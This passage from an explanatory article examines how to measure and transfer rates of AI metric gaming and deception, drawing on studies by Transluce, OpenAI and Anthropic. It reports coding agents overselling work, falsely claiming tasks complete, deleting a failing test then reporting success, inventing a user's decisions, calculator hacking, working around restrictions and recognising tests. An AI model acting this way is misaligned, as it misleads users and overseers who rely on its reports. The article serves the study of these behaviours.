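| Vaid | 7% and 94% | Runs on problems with a faulty test | Alone, and after a teammate's accepted cheat |

Averaging these rates would not give the rate for any real group of agents or tasks, because the result would depend on which tests the researchers could run most often. For example, with METR's two rates for o3, a pool with nine general software runs for every research run would give a rate of about 4%, and a pool with equal numbers of each would give about 15%, even though o3 would have behaved the same way on every task.

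More runs can't fix this problem. They make the average more precise for a particular mixture of tasks, but don't show whether that mixture resembles anyone's actual work. A pooled sample of 100,000 runs might estimate the rate of gaming to within a fraction of a percentage point, and a user with different tasks could still see ten times as much.

Pooling comparisons is easier to defend than pooling rates, because differences in the baseline rate matter less when each comparison comes from one experiment on one model. Vaid pooled ten such comparisons between agents that had seen an accepted cheat and agents that had not. The main estimate was that seeing the cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, while another standard method gave 63. Both estimates are very large, but they differ by almost a factor of two even though the same researcher ran all the experiments with similar tasks.

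The most useful results for someone choosing a model are therefore usually comparisons within one test, where every model faced the same tasks, instructions and definition of gaming. But how models compare can also depend on the test. In Thaman's benchmark, o3 had the second-highest rate of gaming among 13 models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, it gamed less than the average model and never read or changed its opponent's instructions. To predict how often a model will game its metrics in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often its users' tasks offer similar opportunities.

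## Measuring gaming in real use, and applying a rate to another system

Records of real use contain the usual mix of tasks and of good and bad metrics. To measure a rate, researchers draw a random sample of sessions and write instructions, called a *rubric*, that define the behaviour they want to count. A judge applies the rubric to every sampled session, and people label some of the sessions by hand to check how often the judge is wrong. The researchers then divide the number of flagged sessions by the number sampled and correct the result for the judge's errors.

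The sample has to be random because suspicious sessions aren't typical. OpenAI has used models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy. The conversations with these signs were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. They are a good place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, but a rate calculated from them would be too high for ChatGPT as a whole.

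The measured rate also depends on what a study counts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions in 1,639 software projects. They counted a case of misalignment when the developer corrected, rejected or overrode the agent, so the count misses any misalignment the developer didn't notice.

### Overselling in 8,600 coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset of people's work with coding agents, and from Transluce's own use of such agents. The team used a judge that reads the whole session, so a case can count even if the user didn't object.

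The main behaviour was *overselling*, which means making the work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. The judge lists the agent's claims, checks the record for evidence of each one, and assesses whether a reasonable user would be misled. A claim that the tests pass counts as overselling if they failed or the agent never ran them. An admission excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, and overselling still counts if the agent corrects it later.

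The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page the agent couldn't see without logging in.

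| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Pooling the two sources gives a severe rate of about 1.1%, which describes neither of them.

Differences in users, tasks, instructions and models could all have contributed to the gap between the sources. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions, so the 1.8% is largely a rate for that model. Anthropic has since released several newer models. Rates of any overselling on SWE-chat ranged from 17% to 62% across models, but both extremes come from fewer than 50 sessions. Zhang also warns against comparing the models, because people used them for different work.

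The study also measured weakening a review or test without permission. Severe cases of this were about as common on SWE-chat as severe overselling, but almost half of them came from one user. Sessions from the same user aren't independent, so the true uncertainty range for severe overselling is probably wider than the binomial 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.2%.

### How much overselling is metric gaming?

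Some overselling clearly accompanies metric gaming. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. The deletion removed a failure from the results, and the user couldn't tell this from the agent's report.

But an agent can game its tests without overselling its work, for example by writing the expected answers into its code and openly admitting it. It can also oversell its work without raising any score, as it might by claiming to have checked a page it never saw.

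The user's approval is arguably itself a metric, and overselling games it. OpenAI gives this view some support in its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, which explains that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders during training because successful attempts earn a high reward. On this view, most overselling is gaming, but the share could be much smaller if we count only cases in which the agent also defeated a test or another explicit measure. Zhang doesn't separate out these cases, so by the stricter definition the 1.8% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of metric gaming.

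### Correcting for the judge's errors

In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judge was Claude Opus 5. The team ran its rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked some of the severe cases and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled sessions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each severe label, and the team revised the rubrics after reviewing disagreements. These steps mainly remove false alarms and do less to find cases the judge missed. The study doesn't report how often either error occurred.

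A correction requires two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of other sessions that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

*observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true rate gives

*true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

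With an observed rate of 1.8% and an assumed sensitivity of 80%, the answer depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Sessions wrongly flagged, as a share of those without severe overselling | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 98.2% | 1.8% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms account for every flagged session, even though the judge correctly clears 98.2% of innocent sessions. When a behaviour is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Sensitivity matters less here. Lowering the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 60% in the first row raises the estimated true rate from 2.1% to 2.8%.

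A small set of hand labels can't establish the specificity precisely enough. By the rule of three, even zero false alarms in 100 sessions without gaming would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which is higher than the observed rate.

The judge flagged only about 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe, so it can't have raised many false alarms there. If its false-alarm rate was equally low on SWE-chat, the true rate of severe cases there would be about 2%. But over a third of the SWE-chat sessions contained some overselling, compared with 5.7% of Transluce's, which gave the judge more borderline cases to misclassify as severe.

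Researchers can get more from a limited number of hand labels by auditing flagged and unflagged sessions separately. The judge flagged roughly 86 SWE-chat sessions as severe and left about 4,702 unflagged. In a hypothetical audit, reviewers confirm 77 of the 86 and find 3 severe cases in a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions. That suggests the judge missed about 47 cases, which brings the total to about 124, or 2.6% of all sessions. Because the sample contains only 3 severe cases, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.4%, even if the human labels are perfect.

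### Rates from developers' own traffic

AI developers hold far more records than outside researchers, and some have published rates from them. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a monitor to check the written reasoning of two models in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses by o3 and 2.1% of those by GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes falsely claiming to have finished a task, but also things like leaving out citations that the model's instructions require.

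Unlike Transluce, OpenAI reports how accurate its monitor was. On a set of deceptive and honest conversations, its sensitivity was 84% and its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that were real, was 81%. The correction is then simpler:

*true rate = observed × precision / sensitivity*

This gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking, so the errors nearly cancel. But precision falls when deception is rarer, because honest conversations still produce false alarms. The correction works only if deception was about as common in the validation set as in real use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it was. If 5% of the validation conversations were deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. The corrected rates would then be 4.5% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 2.3.

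The system card also reports a test in which OpenAI gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome. In that test, o3 was deceptive in 47% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 17%, eight to ten times their rates in the representative conversations. The test ranked the two models correctly but would have greatly overestimated how often users encountered deception.

OpenAI has since published rates for narrower behaviours. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026. The model claimed to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so in 259 of every 100,000 turns (single model responses). It engaged in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, in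 35 of every 100,000. They call this a form of reward hacking, so 0.035% of turns is perhaps the closest thing to a published rate of metric gaming in a deployed language model, although it covers only one exploit.

The sample left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. It also left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat better than long tasks where agents write and test software.

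Anthropic publishes figures from monitoring its own staff's use of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around restrictions, or started other agents without the usual permission checks, to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Claude Opus 5. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists a rate below 0.0002% for dishonest acts such as planting a security flaw and then "discovering" it.

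| Source | Rate | Share of what | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, SWE-chat | 1.8% | Coding sessions | Severe overselling |
| Transluce, own use | 0.1% | Coding sessions | Severe overselling |
| OpenAI, o3 | 4.8% | Responses | Misrepresenting reasoning or actions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking | 2.1% | Responses | Misrepresenting reasoning or actions |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | Turns in ChatGPT | False claims of completed work |
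| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 0.035% | Turns in ChatGPT | Calculator hacking |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions by staff | Working around restrictions |

Much of the difference between these rates could come from their units. If 0.26% of turns contain a false claim of completed work and turns are independent, about 2.6% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one. An agent can produce hundreds of completions in one session. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would contain a case. Anthropic's rate could therefore correspond to a per-session rate as high as Transluce's 1.8%, although the two rates are for different behaviours.

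### Carrying a rate from one model to the next

Someone who wants a rate for a new system usually has to borrow one from an older system. Williams and colleagues tested how well this works under favourable conditions, where the product and the kinds of request stayed largely the same and the main change was the model. They took real conversations with one ChatGPT model, removed the last response and had the next model write a new one. They used the share of new responses that contained misbehaviour as their forecast for the next model, and later compared it with the rate in real use, using the same graders.

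These are four of their twenty categories, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have worked well for false claims of completed work. For the other three behaviours, it would have been about three times too high or too low. The simulation predicted two of those three changes well but underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in only eleven of the twenty categories, though it did better where rates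 had changed by at least half.

Their forecasts usually came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Anyone who applies a rate to a different product with different users should therefore expect errors at least that large. For many behaviours, a single model's rate also varied more from week to week than rates differed between models, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

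The errors can grow when the requests also differ. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of eleven. The forecasts were least accurate for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking and false claims of completed work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it provides little evidence about tasks that take an agent hours.

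Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. A gaming rate measured in a recognisable test may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, even if the tasks are similar, although this result doesn't show that the model behaves differently in tests.

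### Five conditions and a way to reweight

Before applying a rate of gaming to another system, we should check whether the two systems match in five respects:

- **Quality of the metric:** how many tasks have an exploitable flaw, and how easy the flaws are to find.
- **Optimisation pressure:** how hard training or search pushes the system towards a higher score on this metric.
- **Capability:** whether the system can find the exploit, and whether it can do the task honestly.
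- **Human review:** who looks at the work, how closely, and whether they see more than the score.
- **Chance to iterate:** how many scored attempts the system gets, and whether it can remember or copy what worked.

If only the mixture of tasks differs, we can *reweight* the rate. This means measuring gaming separately for each type of task and then averaging the results in the proportions of the new system:

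*new rate = sum of (share of tasks of each type × rate for that type)*

In a hypothetical test, an agent games 10% of tasks with a known flaw in their check and 0.5% of the rest. Half the test tasks have a known flaw, so the overall rate is 5.25%. A company wants to use the same agent on its own work, where 5% of checks have such a flaw. Its expected rate is

*0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.975%*

or about 1%. Using the test's overall rate would have overestimated the company's gaming more than fivefold.

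For this calculation, the testers must publish the rate for each type of task, not just the headline figure, and the company must know how many of its checks are flawed. It could have engineers inspect a random sample, but they will miss some flaws. The 0.5% rate for the remaining tasks also matters, because those tasks produce almost half of the company's expected gaming. If all of that 0.5% is false alarms by the judge, the company's true rate is closer to 0.5% than to 1%.

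Reweighting the old results can't correct for a difference in the agent itself. If a more capable agent gamed 30% of the tasks that had a flawed check, the company's rate would be about 2%, but the testers would have to run the new agent to find this out. Similarly, adjusting for review and iteration requires measuring gaming with and without them.

### From the historical record to systems in use today

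The older results come from very different conditions than those of a coding agent at work in a company:

| Condition | Older evolutionary programs | Coding agents in use today |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the metric | Simulators with bugs, incomplete tests and faulty test scripts | Customers' own tests, with an unknown share of flaws |
| Optimisation pressure | A long search for a high score on one metric | Heavy training on other graders, usually none on the customer's tests |
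| Capability | Mostly random changes, with no understanding of the task | Able to read the tests, edit them or look up an answer |
| Human review | Researchers examined selected results, sometimes years later | Users see the work at once but may check only part of it |
| Chance to iterate | Many scored attempts at the same task | Fewer attempts, but with feedback and sometimes memory |

GenProg, an evolutionary repair program, and a modern agent clearly differ in capability and in their chance to iterate, and these differences may push the rate of gaming in opposite directions. GenProg exploited the tests for 62% of the defects known to have an exploitable gap. If a modern agent honestly repaired nine in ten of the defects that GenProg gamed, and gamed the rest, its rate would be about 6%. But the agent could also edit the tests or find gaps that GenProg's simple changes couldn't exploit,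 which would raise the rate by an unknown amount.

The optimisation pressure also differs. GenProg searched for code that passed the same tests used to score it. A released language model usually doesn't change while people use it, so a customer's tests affect only what it does within a session. Habits from earlier training can still carry over. Cursor's Composer is closer to GenProg because it learns from live traffic.

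Human review is harder to compare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. A user who leaves those details to the agent may not notice how it got a test to pass. The analysis treats passing tests as evidence of success, so it could count a gamed session as successful.

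The quality of customers' metrics is unknown, so even the rates from program repair, which have proper denominators, can't be used to estimate how often a company's coding agent games its metrics. The catalogues are even less useful because they contain no rates to reweight for any type of task.

### Optimisers with no published rate

Besides coding agents and chatbots, the optimisers in use include recommender systems, which choose videos and posts to increase clicks or viewing time, and systems that set prices, place advertisements or plan deliveries. There seems to be no published rate of metric gaming for any of these other systems, although their operators often hold detailed records of what the systems did and how they scored.

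Counting would be difficult even with those records. One exploit in a recommender may affect millions of its choices, so the share of choices affected could differ greatly from the share of systems with an exploit. The operator would also need evidence beyond the metric, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they were glad to have watched the videos that held their attention longest.

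Above all, the operator would have to state its true objective. If a shop wants only profit, a pricing system that earns more by charging more meets that objective, even if customers dislike it. But if the shop wants lasting profit and scores the system on this month's sales margin, the system can game that metric by raising prices until regular customers leave.
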